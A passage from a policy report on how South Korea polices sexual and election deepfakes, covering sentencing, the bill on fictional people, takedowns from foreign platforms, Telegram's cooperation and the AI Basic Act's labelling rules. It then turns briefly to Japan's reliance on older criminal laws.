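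The police also have their own deepfake detector, a classifier trained on 5.2 million data points. They had used it in 1,636 investigations, according to ThreatCluster, whose summary gives no accuracy figure. New image generators keep appearing, so the police would need to test the detector regularly on recent cases.

In most sexual deepfake cases, a detector is of limited use. The victim knows she never posed for the picture, and detectives need to find out who made it. Detection helps more when officers have to sort thousands of seized files or can't tell whether a video shows a real assault. The National Forensic Service used a separate model in 15 cases in the first half of 2025, according to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes* (2025). *Police deploy an AI detection program to tackle sexual exploitation materials* (Kim, 2026) describes a newer police program that cut 320 hours of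 investigation to three.

### Sentences

Police totals stop when a case goes to prosecutors, and much less is known about what happens next. An analysis by the broadcaster MBC, cited by Gong, found that about half of the defendants tried over fake sexual material received suspended sentences. Chang Dahye, a researcher at the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice, told Gong that many judges consider the damage less serious than in assaults involving physical contact. The analysis and Chang's comment both predate the 2024 amendment.

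South Korean courts can suspend a prison sentence of up to three years. The sexual violence law sets no minimum sentence for making or sharing a deepfake without a profit motive, so a judge can easily stay within that limit. Suspending a sentence is harder under the minors' law, which sets a minimum of five years for making such material, though a judge who finds mitigating circumstances can go lower.

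The sentencing guidelines, *디지털 성범죄 양형기준* (2021), give a normal range of five to nine years for making sexual material of minors, and two and a half to six years with mitigation, so a suspended sentence is possible even for that crime. The normal range for buying such material is ten months to two years. The guidelines also cover the deepfake article of the sexual violence law, but the 2021 version predates the offences of keeping and watching sexual deepfakes. They apply only to defendants aged 19 or over, so they don't cover most of the people police catch for deepfake crimes.

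The heaviest known sentences are for crimes with many victims. In October 2024 a Seoul court sentenced a 40-year-old Seoul National University graduate to ten years for sexual deepfakes of at least 61 women, according to Daum's *SNU graduate sentenced to 10 years in prison over deepfakes*. Some of the victims were minors, and the court convicted him under the minors' law. At the lighter end, a Telegram deepfake operator got probation. Daum's *Online legal community faces backlash over deepfake sentence tips* reported that a post about his case had been pinned by the administrators of an online forum run by a law firm that defends people accused of sex crimes.

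Children under 14 have no criminal liability in South Korea, but those aged 10 to 13 can go before a juvenile court, which may order measures such as supervision or education. From January to November 2024, police counted 94 sexual deepfake suspects in that age group, about one in six of all suspects. Older teenagers can face either an ordinary criminal trial or the juvenile court.

Schools can discipline pupils separately from the criminal process, and sometimes faster. In July 2026 police in South Chungcheong province referred a high-school pupil to prosecutors for making and sharing deepfakes of three classmates in May. The school violence committee had reportedly already ordered him to change schools (The Asia Business Daily, *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*, 2026).

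### The Goyang acquittal and the bill on fictional people

A district court in Goyang, near Seoul, acquitted a man accused of sharing sexual deepfakes by posting AI-generated pictures of naked women in a Telegram room. His lawyer argued that the women did not exist. The court held that the evidence did not establish whether there were any real victims, according to *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026), which cites a 2025 newspaper report.

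The offence protects real people, so prosecutors have to show that the image depicts one. In a typical school case, a pupil recognises herself and goes to the police. In the Goyang case, the women were apparently strangers, and doubt about whether they existed counted in the defendant's favour.

Detection software would not have shown whether the woman was real. It can identify an image as AI-made, which both sides in Goyang accepted, but an invented woman can look just as synthetic as a real one whose photograph was fed into the model. To prove she was real, investigators would need the source photograph, the prompt or the victim herself. A man who shares deepfakes of a real woman could use the same defence and might go free if she is not identified.

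Representative Huh Young and nine other members of the ruling Democratic Party have introduced a bill to close a gap in the law by punishing people who use AI to make or share sexual material showing a fictional person who could be mistaken for a real one. They would face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. People who buy, keep or watch the material would face up to three years or 30 million won. In August 2026 the bill was before a subcommittee of parliament's Legislation and Judiciary Committee for detailed review.

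Its sponsors argue that the existing law makes it hard to prosecute people when no victim can be found, and that such material causes humiliation and disgust. The enforcement argument is stronger, because if "she isn't real" works as a defence, sellers have an incentive to use strangers' faces and delete the originals. The minors' law also offers a precedent, since it already covers depictions clearly recognisable as minors.

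But the bill would set the same maximum penalties whether or not there is a victim. A man who generated sexual content depicting an imaginary adult and showed nobody would face up to seven years in prison, the same as one who made a deepfake of his colleague. The existing offence rests on consent, which an imaginary person cannot give or refuse, so the bill needs another justification, such as public decency or the risk that a real victim goes unrecognised. South Korea already punishes distributing obscene material online, though with a maximum of only one year in prison, so the bill's largest addition would be to criminalise private use.

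The phrase "could be mistaken for a real individual" would exclude cartoons and obvious fantasy, but it doesn't narrow the bill much, since good image generators now produce people who meet that test by default. Parliament could deal with most of the Goyang problem through a smaller change. It could limit the new offence to distributing realistic images, with a lower maximum penalty, and keep possession a crime only when there is a real victim.

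### Does punishment deter teenagers?

Police credit tougher penalties and a government-wide response for the 26.6% fall in deepfake offences in the first ten months of 2026. The timing fits that explanation, but reports were bound to fall after a national scandal pushed them to a peak. Even after the fall, police recorded nearly four offences a day, about twice the rate before August 2024. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reported that more than 17,000 sexual deepfake videos had come up for a media regulator's review by August 2026, more than in all of 2025. Both trends are possible because police count offences and the regulator counts videos.

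Deterrence also depends on whether offenders know about the seven-year maximum sentence. Cho Seung-no, who leads a Seoul police cybercrime team, told the August forum that many young suspects seemed to have treated deepfakes as entertainment to share with friends and said they hadn't realised it was a serious offence. Suspects have a reason to plead ignorance, but the claim is more believable from a pupil who swapped pictures in a class chat than from the 15-year-old who, according to The Star, made 590 videos of female celebrities and ran three Telegram channels with more than 800 users.

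Knowing the law does not always stop people either. The Seoul police officer had been investigated for a similar offence before he joined the force, according to Huanqiu, which cites the South Korean news agency Yonhap. Prosecutors suspended the indictment, dropping the case without a trial. Investigators now believe that from March 2022 to July 2026 he made sexual deepfakes of people he knew. That period includes the scandal, the new law and his police career. He may have thought that nobody would trace him on Telegram. If so, solving a larger share of cases would do more to deter people like him than raising the maximum sentence again.

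The argument for education is that it could teach teenagers that fake images do harm. Speakers at a conference in November 2026 said that preventing repeat offences means correcting offenders' belief that a fake image harms nobody, 이데일리 reported. A lesson could explain that classmates who know the picture is fake can still use it to humiliate the person in it. Chang told Gong that most men who consume this material want to belittle women and win each other's approval by doing so. If Chang is right, education has a harder task, because boys who want to humiliate a classmate already understand that the picture hurts her. A lesson for them would have to change what their friends approve of.

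The next year-long crackdown began on 1 November 2026. Police plan to send officers into schools to teach pupils, and to produce online material for them. If schools introduced the lessons in stages, researchers could test whether they work by comparing reports and anonymous surveys between schools that have started and schools that have not. The surveys would be essential, because a good lesson might persuade more victims to come forward and so raise the police figures.

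## South Korea's attempts to get deepfakes removed from foreign platforms

A sexual deepfake can stay online after police arrest the man who made it, because other members of the chat room where he shared it may already have saved it or posted it on a foreign website. Korean officials can ask the site to remove the file, but they can rarely force it to.

### One victim's report

Suppose Minji, a university student, learns that people are sharing a deepfake video of her in a Telegram room and that someone has copied it to a pornography site abroad. She can go to the police or call 1366, which the government has made the single contact number for victims, according to an official's column in Seoul Shinmun (2026), *디지털 성범죄, 삭제를 넘어 근절로*.

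Her case can then go to the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response, a government-run support centre, which looks for copies of the video and asks each site to delete them. Its core task is to get material deleted and stop it spreading, but it also refers victims for counselling, legal advice and medical care, according to *Placing Survivors First*, a study by Hwang, Han and Kim (2025) for the United Nations Development Programme.

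Meanwhile the police ask Telegram for data to try to identify the person behind the account. They also pass the video to the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), which reviews online content and can ask a site to delete it. If a foreign site ignores the request, the KCSC asks Korean internet providers to block access. As a last resort, the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family can write to the company that hosts the site and ask it to stop hosting it.

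| Who | What they can do for Minji | Where their power ends | Published speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Trace the suspect, request account data, refer the video to the KCSC | Can't force a foreign company to answer | Telegram says it answers data requests in 2 to 10 hours |
| Support centre | Find copies and request deletion | Foreign sites can ignore it | Under a minute to process each request, as a target |
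| KCSC | Request deletion, ask Korean providers to block | Foreign sites can ignore it | 24 hours on average to review an item |
| Internet providers | Stop customers in Korea from reaching a site | Can't delete the file | None |
| Gender ministry | Ask a host to suspend a site | The host can refuse | None |

### How much material, and how fast

In the 2025 crackdown, police recorded 4,413 cybersex offences and asked the KCSC to delete or block 36,135 videos, about eight per offence. The English text in Financial News says the support centre helped 28,356 victims, but that is so many more than the recorded offences that it probably counts instances of support, and one victim can need many. The video and support figures both cover secretly filmed and other sexual material as well as deepfakes.

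The KCSC issued 33,869 requests for deletion or blocking in the first half of 2026, according to *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단* (박, 2026). The article lists 16,179 of them as sexual deepfakes, which looks like a misprint for 15,179, since only the lower number fits its total and its stated share of 44.8%. Most of the deepfakes showed Korean celebrities, typically pop idols. Companies also took down 18,643 items voluntarily, nearly twice as many as a year earlier.

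Naver, Kakao, Google, Meta and other large platforms deleted or blocked about 140,000 illegal videos and images in 2025. But officials found about 210,000 videos on the "Korean adult content" board of one overseas site, which took payment in won and had ignored repeated takedown requests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Even After Takedown Requests, 210,000 'Korean Adult Content' Videos Flood Overseas Site"*. In July 2026 the gender ministry wrote to the site's host, whose terms forbid sexual material involving minors.

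Minji cannot tell from these figures how long her video will stay up, because the published times measure steps in the process, and sites can ignore deletion requests however quickly they arrive. Seoul City's *AI가 온라인상 성착취영상 찾아내 삭제 신고까지 6분* (2025) reports that the city government cut the time between its software finding a video and reporting it for deletion from three hours to six minutes. In April 2026 the ministry announced that it would automate deletion requests to about 20,000 sites and expected each to take less than a minute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sexual Crime Materials Automatically Detected and Reported 24/7 by AI*.

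The KCSC's 24-hour review also depends on having commissioners. In August 2026, the head of the KCSC's team against the spread of illegal material told an Amnesty International forum that a ten-month vacancy after commissioners' terms expired had left 69,000 items unprocessed. That is about a year's work at the pace of early 2026. Pressian's *디지털 성범죄 대응, 차단 넘어 피해자 회복에 초점 맞춰야* (2026) quotes him as saying it was wretched to hear victims' suffering and be unable to act.

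Other speakers at the forum objected to what the government counts. Kim Yeo-jin, who runs the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, said that victims feel estranged when they read announcements of record numbers of deletions while their own images remain online. Heo Min-sook, a researcher at parliament's research service, wanted an indicator of when a victim's suffering ended and how quickly her daily life recovered. That would be harder to measure than the number of days between a report and the disappearance of the last known copy, and the support centre presumably already has most of the dates needed to count those days.

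### How Telegram came to cooperate

The KCSC had been sending Telegram removal requests since 2019. Telegram deleted the material but never confirmed the deletions, so staff had to check by hand whether each item was gone, according to *Telegram deletes 25 deepfake videos at Korea's request*.

On 2 September 2024, as the chat-room scandal grew, police announced their first investigation of Telegram, on suspicion of abetting sexual deepfake crimes. Woo Jong-soo, head of the National Office of Investigation, acknowledged that Telegram did not readily give account information to investigators in South Korea or elsewhere, including the United States (The Korea Times, 2024).

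Telegram's public stance changed within a day. On 3 September the KCSC announced that the company had apologised and removed 25 deepfakes the commission had specified. Telegram also gave the commission a dedicated email address. At their first face-to-face meeting, on 27 and 28 September, Telegram promised to delete illegal material promptly whenever the KCSC asked, to set up another hotline and to consult the police. The promise to delete material also covered obscenity, prostitution, drugs and gambling, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Telegram "Zero Tolerance for Deepfake Sexual Crimes"*.

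Police, unlike the KCSC, wanted the names behind the accounts. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, had changed its policy so the company could give investigators phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify an internet connection. Woo said on 30 September that it remained to be seen whether Telegram would do so in practice, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Police Accelerate Deepfake Sex Crime Investigation*.

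From October 2024 to June 2025, Telegram answered more than 95% of police requests and supplied over 1,000 sets of user data, including subscriber details and IP logs, according to *Telegram increases cooperation with South Korean police in criminal investigations* (Choi, 2025). Police had to submit requests in a fixed format, and Telegram checked each one against its own policies and international law.

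The first person arrested using this data was a key operator of a group chat used to abuse 234 victims, according to The Korea Times' *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* (2025). In May 2025, police in South Gyeongsang province used Telegram's help and an undercover operation to arrest a high-school student who had made and shared deepfakes, along with 23 others.

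South Korea's inquiry probably did less than France's to bring about Telegram's cooperation. French police had arrested Durov in August 2024 over alleged failures to stop crime on the app, and the KCSC had asked French authorities for urgent help. Kim Seung-joo, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, also linked the change to the arrest, Digital Journal reported. He said Telegram risked losing its biggest selling point, its reputation for never cooperating with any government. Later press accounts of the cooperation mention no charges against the company in South Korea.

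Telegram said in 2026 that it was still cooperating with Korean authorities. Its chief operating and compliance officer, Sandeep Yadav, told a parliamentary audit on 12 October that the company ran a 24-hour help desk for them, answered data requests within two to ten hours and had an agent in the country (ZDNet Korea, 2026). Police had said in early 2025 that Telegram responded within 24 hours. Yadav also said that AI software looked for sexual exploitation material and that less of this material was circulating, but he gave no figures.

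A platform's fast replies help police only once they know which account to ask about. The Seoul police officer arrested in September 2026, for example, had allegedly shared deepfakes on the platform for more than two years, Jung reported. Offenders can also switch apps, and by 2025 some were moving to Signal, SimpleX and Viber. Experts call this a balloon effect, because squeezing crime out of one app makes it swell in another. Signal's end-to-end encryption makes it nearly impossible for investigators to read its conversations, even with forensic tools.

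### Data requests to foreign services

Police sent foreign messaging services and platforms 26,697 requests for data and got answers to about 15,466, or 58%, according to figures presented at the August forum and reported by The Korea Times. There is no published breakdown by company.

In early 2025 police and Telegram exchanged about three inquiries and responses a day, or some 1,100 a year. If the 26,697 requests also cover about a year, Telegram received only about 4% of them, and the answer rate excluding Telegram would still be about 56%. Most of the 11,000 unanswered requests must therefore have gone to other companies. An answer can also be a refusal, so the share of requests that produced usable data could be well below 58%.

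Victims who want an image removed from Google's search results must report it to the company. In September 2026, South Korea's privacy regulator began investigating Google after details from such removal requests appeared on outside websites, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea investigates Google over exposure of digital sex crime data*. The head of Google Korea apologised to parliament in October.

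At the same hearing, Kim Woo-young, a member of the ruling party, asked Google to drop the one-time password from its reporting form and to connect the form directly to the support centre's deletion system. The second change would spare victims from filing each report themselves. Google promised only to discuss solutions with its head office.

### Why a blocked video stays online

Kim Byung-joon, who leads the KCSC team against the spread of illegal material, told the forum that "compliance is rare" when the commission asks overseas sites to remove content, and that "there is no practical way to compel them to do so". Of the 26,658 sites the support centre had listed while helping victims, 95.5% ran on servers abroad.

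Blocking a site only stops Korean internet providers from delivering it. If the site with Minji's video is blocked, the file stays on a server in, say, the United States, and often in copies that a content delivery network (CDN) keeps in several countries to make pages load faster. A viewer in Tokyo can still watch it, and so can a viewer in Seoul who uses a VPN, which makes the connection appear to come from another country. Either can download the video and post it back into a Korean chat room.

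Of 34,628 sites that the centre had recorded since 2018, 6,683 were still live in 2026. Users in South Korea could reach 3,832 of these directly and 2,851 through a VPN, according to iNews24's *정부, '불법사이트 특별수사팀' 신설* (2026). Some sites change their address whenever providers block the old one, which officials call domain shuttling. Newer encryption also makes blocking harder, because it can hide from a provider which site a customer is visiting. The government plans to introduce technology to deal with this in the first half of 2027.

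In August 2026 the government decided to target the sites themselves. A month later it reported that the number of live sites had fallen by 29%, from 6,683 to 4,736 (박, 2026, *불법 성착취물 사이트 29% 줄었다...운영자 32명 검거·27억원 환수*). Police had arrested 32 operators and shut 66 sites, and in 16 cases they also caught the developers and deleted the original videos.

Those 66 sites are only about one in thirty of the 1,947 that dropped out of the count. The rest may have closed for other reasons, moved to addresses that nobody had listed yet, or become harder to reach from South Korea. But the 16 cases are the best result for victims in the Korean record, because police deleted the originals that other copies come from.

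### Treaties, liaison offices and duties for platforms

Cho Seung-no, the Seoul police team leader, urged South Korea to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Its members agree to preserve and share electronic evidence for one another's investigations, through contact points that operate around the clock. The Council of Europe invited South Korea to join in 2023, but the country has not done so. Membership would help most with data held in other member countries, including the United States, and much less with companies based elsewhere. It would not require any website to delete Minji's video, because the convention covers crimes and evidence, not takedowns.

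Police also want liaison offices, or "Korean desks", in countries where large platforms are based. Telegram's record gives the idea some support, since a dedicated address and a hotline replaced years of unconfirmed requests, but Telegram opened those channels after its founder's arrest. A liaison officer would help most with companies that are willing to cooperate but slow, and could do little about a site that makes its money from the videos.

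The August 2026 plan relies more on pressure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Integrated Government Response Led by the Gender Equality Ministry* (2026). Officials would ask hosts and CDNs to stop serving sites that refuse removal requests, and would pass victims' complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission. They would also make setting up an illegal site a separate crime and ban advertising on such sites. Gambling firms placed about 80% of the roughly 40,000 banner advertisements officials found, so the ban would mostly affect businesses that already break the law. Hosts and CDNs look like better targets because they are legitimate companies with contracts and reputations to protect.

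Officials are also considering legal duties for each company involved, from platforms to internet providers. Fines could work against Google, which has a Korean subsidiary and Korean customers, but an anonymous site with no assets in the country has little reason to pay them. Choung Wan, a law professor at Kyung Hee University, told The Korea Times that police have no direct jurisdiction over overseas platforms and can only request cooperation.

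### Objections on privacy and free expression

The plan would require platforms to report users' IDs and IP addresses when they find suspected sexual exploitation material. Police now ask platforms about particular suspects, but under the plan platforms would report people nobody had accused. Software would presumably do much of the searching, and a wrong match could put an innocent person in a police file. The government cites the United States as a precedent, since platforms there must already report sexual material involving children to a national centre. The comparison is reasonable as long as the Korean duty stays as narrow as the American one.

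If the new reporting duty covers only sexual exploitation material of minors, it would miss many deepfakes. Cho told the forum that the Supreme Court had recently held that a child's face on an adult's body does not count as such material, so platforms would not have to report the kind of image that pupils often make of their classmates. The iNews24 account implies that the duty covers adults too, which would take it well beyond the American model.

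Disclosure of users' identities can also spread from one crime to others. Telegram's 2024 promise on removals already covered gambling and obscenity as well as deepfakes, and the process used to identify a deepfake maker could also identify an anonymous critic of the government. According to Gong, Durov wrote in September 2024 that Telegram wanted to find the right balance between privacy and security with regulators. The company's check on each request gives users some protection, but outsiders can't see how strict it is. Regular figures on requests by type of offence would let them judge.

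Blocking raises a different objection because it closes a whole site to everyone in the country. The plan would let the gender minister directly ask the three main telecoms companies to block a site that keeps refusing deletion requests, and the KCSC would treat near-identical sites as already reviewed. A politician could act before an independent body had looked at the site, and software that misjudged similarity could block a lawful one. The government's best argument is that during the ten-month vacancy, waiting for the KCSC meant waiting indefinitely. Parliament could address both concerns by letting the minister's block take effect immediately but expire unless the commission or a court confirmed it within about a week.

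The plan's most intrusive idea is "active defence", which would let investigators hack into a site to collect evidence and delete the originals. British police can already hack under a special warrant in serious cases. Deletion would help Minji more than any block, but investigators would be destroying data on a server in another country, perhaps without that country's consent. They might also destroy evidence they need. The government has promised to study whether this is feasible and legal before it changes the law.

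## South Korea's labelling duty for AI companies and its ban on election deepfakes

Police and takedown officials can act only once a fake exists, but South Korea's AI Basic Act applies earlier, to the company whose service generates the content. The country's election law goes further and bans realistic AI content from campaigns in the three months before a vote.

### What AI companies must tell users

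The labelling duty began on 22 January 2026. Digital Today reported that the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, confirmed the date on 21 January. Some articles, including one on Sina, say the whole Act took effect in July, probably because of a mix-up with the follow-up amendments.

Article 31 of the Act sets three duties, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. First, a company must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI, for instance in its terms of use or on the screen. Second, it must label the output as AI-generated, with either a label people can notice or a hidden one that software can read. If it uses a hidden label, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the item. Third, it must give a notice that users can clearly recognise for sound, images and video that are hard to distinguish from reality, so a hidden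 label is not enough for these.

Korean officials call this realistic material "deepfakes" even when it doesn't show a real person. An AI-generated image of a sunrise over a lake would count if it looked like a photograph.

The ministry's guidelines also distinguish between content that stays inside a service and content that users download or share.

| Output | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
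| Chatbot replies inside the service | A notice at the start, or a logo on continuous display |
| Game characters that use AI | A mark in the character's name, or a notice in its first lines |
| Downloaded images, audio or video that nobody would mistake for real | A visible or audible label, or a hidden label plus one notice |
| Downloaded realistic video | A visible sign, such as a logo, for the whole playing time |
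| Downloaded realistic audio | A spoken notice at the beginning |

South Korea's rule for realistic video is much stricter than China's, which requires only two seconds of text. Trimming the start of a Korean clip would leave the logo in place, but cropping the corner would remove it.

The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reported that clear labels on such content are mandatory "without exception". The Act is more flexible with artistic and creative works. A film company's supplier can put the notice at a different point from the main content, or convey it by non-visible means, so it does not spoil the scene. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explained in a column for iNews24 that companies also need not give notice when the use of AI is obvious or only for internal work.

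### Small fines, and none yet

The maximum fine is 30 million won, the same as for a person who watches a sexual deepfake. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users, failing to name a local representative, and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a breach. A missing label on a downloaded picture is not one of them, so the ministry would first have to order the company to add the label and could fine the company only if it refused.

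The ministry's suspension of investigations and fines lasts until January 2027 at the earliest. It does not cover cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. An app that produced sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls could plausibly qualify as an exception. By early December 2026, no investigation, corrective order or fine over labelling had become public.

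The ministry has instead offered companies confidential legal and technical advice through a help desk that it opened at a software industry association on the Act's first day, according to the Asia Business Daily's *On Day One of the AI Basic Law, 'On-Site Support' Begins*. Transparency was the most common subject of the desk's online queries. The next most common, with 117 of the 461 queries, was whether a product counts as "high-impact" AI, the Act's term for systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights.

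Some companies complain that the hidden label is of little practical use. Even if they choose it to keep a caption off a customer's picture, they must still add a notice, 조 reported. The complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the guidelines accept a single notice at download, which leaves the picture itself without a caption.

The newspaper Busan Ilbo reported that in October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, sought wider changes, asking for 19 revisions and objecting that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers. The labelling duty already has an exception for internal work, so the objection probably concerns the Act's other duties more than labels.

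### Domestic and foreign companies

Naver, South Korea's largest search company, has a labelling duty as an AI developer because it offers its own model, HyperCLOVA. Wrtn, a Korean company that builds a writing service on AI models, has the same duty because it uses AI to serve customers. Kakao must label what its own AI services produce, but the Act does not require it to label an AI picture that one user sends another over KakaoTalk, its messaging app.

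The Act also covers foreign services that affect users in South Korea. A company without an office there must name a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in the country. It must also name one if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order.

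The thresholds cover companies the size of OpenAI and Google but not small foreign apps, which may well be the least willing to comply. A face-swap app with 50,000 Korean users still has to label its output, but the ministry would have nobody in the country to contact about it.

### Why the person who posts is exempt

The Act's exemption for people who merely use AI tools also covers professionals. Shin & Kim's examples include a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora and a film studio that uses AI to make an actor look younger. The developer of that technology and the firm that sells it to studios must comply, but the studio and the streaming service that shows the film are exempt.

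The ministry describes labels as a minimum safety measure against the misuse of deepfakes and says it wants to regulate as little as possible. Companies can label millions of files automatically, whereas a duty on users would apply to any office worker who uses AI to write a memo.

But the choice leaves a large gap once content has been downloaded. Shin & Kim say there is no legal basis for punishing anyone other than an AI company for removing a label while content circulates. If the seller in the earlier example used a Korean app to make his video of the doctor, the app would have to keep a logo on screen throughout, but he could crop it out and post the clip without breaching the AI Basic Act. In China he would break the rules both by removing the logo and by failing to declare the clip.

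Advertising is the most obvious place to close the gap. A bill to amend the Network Act, the main law on online services, would require those who publish advertisements to label AI content. It was still before parliament when Shin & Kim described it in March 2026. The rule would cover the seller's video even if he made it with an open-weight model on his own computer.

Members of parliament have also proposed changing companies' labelling duty. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from the ruling party's Kim Woo-young, would exempt simple editing help such as colour correction or generating a background. Exempting backgrounds could go too far, since a generated background can seriously mislead people by placing a real politician at a riot that never happened.

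Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition member, proposed that model developers add the hidden label and that services built on their models add the visible one. This division suits the technology, because a small service that buys access to someone else's model often can't embed a hidden label in its output. The proposal would do nothing about what happens after a user downloads the file.

The European Union's rules, in force since August 2026, also require businesses that use AI to make deepfakes, such as advertisers or studios, to disclose that they have done so. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, told ZDNet Korea that the government might consult the EU's criteria when it revises the Act's deepfake clause.

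### The ban on deepfakes before a vote

The election law does apply to people who post deepfakes. Since January 2024, Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act has banned anyone from making, editing, sharing, screening or posting realistic AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $7,000 to $35,000). Before that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it clearly, and those who don't can receive an administrative fine of up to 10 million won.

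The ban applies whether or not the content is false. A flattering video of a candidate hugging voters she never met is as illegal as one of her taking a bribe. Labelling a deepfake does not make it legal either. The Asia Business Daily (2026) made this point in its headline when Prime Minister Kim Min-seok promised strict punishment in April.

The 90-day ban on election deepfakes began on 5 March for the local elections of 3 June 2026. The first known police complaint of that campaign was made earlier, by 9 February, and accused a candidate over a deepfake video containing false information, according to the OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026), a software-written summary. The complaint must therefore have rested on the false content or a missing label rather than on the ban.

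Officials prepared early for the election. The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Prosecution-Police Statement on Responding to Fake News* (2026) reported that prosecutors and police promised in February to pursue the first people to spread a deepfake. The prime minister held his meeting on fair elections more than a month earlier than usual because of AI-made false news, according to a government press release. Ahn's *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (2026) reported that the interior ministry also helped build a detection model for the vote. A detector is more useful in election cases than in sexual deepfake cases because the election offence depends on whether AI made the content.

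### What the election figures measure

In the parliamentary election of April 2024, the first under the ban, the National Election Commission found 388 illegal deepfake posts, according to Korean press reports. In the presidential election of June 2025, it made 10,510 requests to delete such posts. By 27 May 2026, a week before the local elections, it had made 10,319 requests, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

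Video generators became far better and cheaper in 2024, and the jump after that year is too large to be explained by counting alone. But the totals also depend on the commission's effort, because it can only ask platforms to delete what its staff find or the public reports. The totals for 2025 and 2026 are similar but come from different kinds of election. The presidential campaign was a two-month contest for one office, whereas the local elections filled thousands of posts over a longer season. A fake about a county council candidate will usually reach fewer people than one about a presidential candidate.

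These totals don't measure reach. If 500 accounts repost one clip, the commission may have to send 500 requests, and a clip with ten views counts the same as one with a million. The totals don't measure harm either, because the ban covers praise as well as smears. To judge harm, the commission would need to publish how many posts made false claims, how many views each post had before removal, and how long it stayed online.

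Few people have faced action compared with the number of posts. OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) records that the commission took legal action against three people over deepfake videos and images in the 2025 campaign, or one person for every 3,500 deletion requests. The commission may have acted against others after the summary appeared in late May.

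Larger police totals cover much more than deepfakes. Officers had caught 921 people for smears and false news by 27 May 2026, 550 of them in roughly the previous six weeks. The Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* reports 4,191 suspects for election offences of all kinds. The deadline for prosecuting offences connected with the vote was 3 December 2026, so prosecutors should already have filed most of the charges.

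Supporters of the ban can argue that a fake released two days before a vote does its damage before anyone can correct it, and that people can crop off a label. Critics can object that the law also bans honest uses. As worded, it would stop a candidate who had lost her voice to illness from campaigning with a synthetic copy of it, even with a clear notice. A voter's satirical clip could be a crime if it looked real and supported a candidate. The law could keep most of its benefit if it banned only realistic fakes that mislead voters about what someone said or did, and required labels on the rest.

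### The law on false information

The Network Act amendments of July 2026 cover even malicious reviews on delivery apps and posts on parenting forums, whether or not anyone used AI. According to Jung (2026), *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules*, individuals on services such as YouTube or TikTok risk fivefold damages if they have posted at least three items in three months and have more than 100,000 subscribers or monthly views. Courts can award these damages only if the person deliberately spread false information that caused harm, in order to gain an unfair advantage such as money or political influence.

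The media regulator can also impose a penalty of up to 1 billion won (about $656,000) on those who keep distributing material after a court has confirmed that it is false. Digital Today reports that a criminal conviction, a damages ruling or an order for a news outlet to publish a correction can trigger this penalty. A platform that leaves up content confirmed as unlawful faces a surcharge, and its chief executive can face prosecution if the platform defies a government order to remove the content.

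The fivefold damages don't apply to an anonymous account with 200 followers, even though such an account can be the first to post a harmful deepfake. The law affects established channels and newsrooms most, and journalists have led the opposition. The Journalists Association of Korea warned of an "unavoidable chilling effect" from repeated lawsuits, and the Seoul Foreign Correspondents' Club also raised concerns, the Associated Press reported. More than 140,000 people signed a petition for repeal within a month. Some experts expect friction with the United States because several of the largest platforms are American.

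The Korea Media and Communications Commission replied that private platforms, not the government, will decide whether flagged content is false. It added that reporting in the public interest is exempt from damages. The exemption does offer protection, though a newspaper may have to go through a lawsuit to show that it applies. The argument about platforms is less reassuring, because Kim Hong-yeol, a professor at Duksung Women's University, predicts that companies will remove legitimate content to avoid liability.

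The companies seem reluctant to judge ambiguous posts themselves. Naver told Jung that it would send such cases to the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization, an industry body, and expected to do so often at first. A source said that Kakao planned to do the same because it cannot investigate the motives behind each post. Outside review could limit hasty deletions, but only if platforms leave disputed posts online while they wait.

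## Japan's use of older criminal laws against sexual deepfakes

Japan has no offence of making a sexual deepfake. A man who makes one of an adult colleague and keeps it on his laptop without showing it to anyone probably commits no crime there, while in South Korea he faces up to seven years in prison.

This gap drew public anger in August 2026, when ads for a service called FaceSwitch spread on Japanese social media. A customer uploads one photograph of a face, and the software puts it on a performer in a pornographic video. The service promised to turn "the girl you like" into a porn actress and claimed more than 300,000 users, according to 秋山 (2026), in *「好きな子をAV女優に」30万人が使った生成AIサービスから、エロと技術と、最後は愛の話まで*, a post on a technology blog. The lawyer Kazuma Higuchi told a news site that purely private use was probably legal for now. The site's domain dates from September 2023, so the service may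 have operated for years before the ads spread.

The government has chosen to rely on older laws. When parliament was debating the AI law in May 2025, Toshiko Takeya, a Komeito member, asked whether it would help prevent AI-generated sexual images of children and adults. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge of the bill, answered that police would use existing criminal laws, and that the government could investigate harder cases and offer guidance, according to 国会まるごとナビ, a site that quotes the official minutes. The penalties described in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* would not change this, because they concern AI companies and other dangers.

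### Four laws and their gaps

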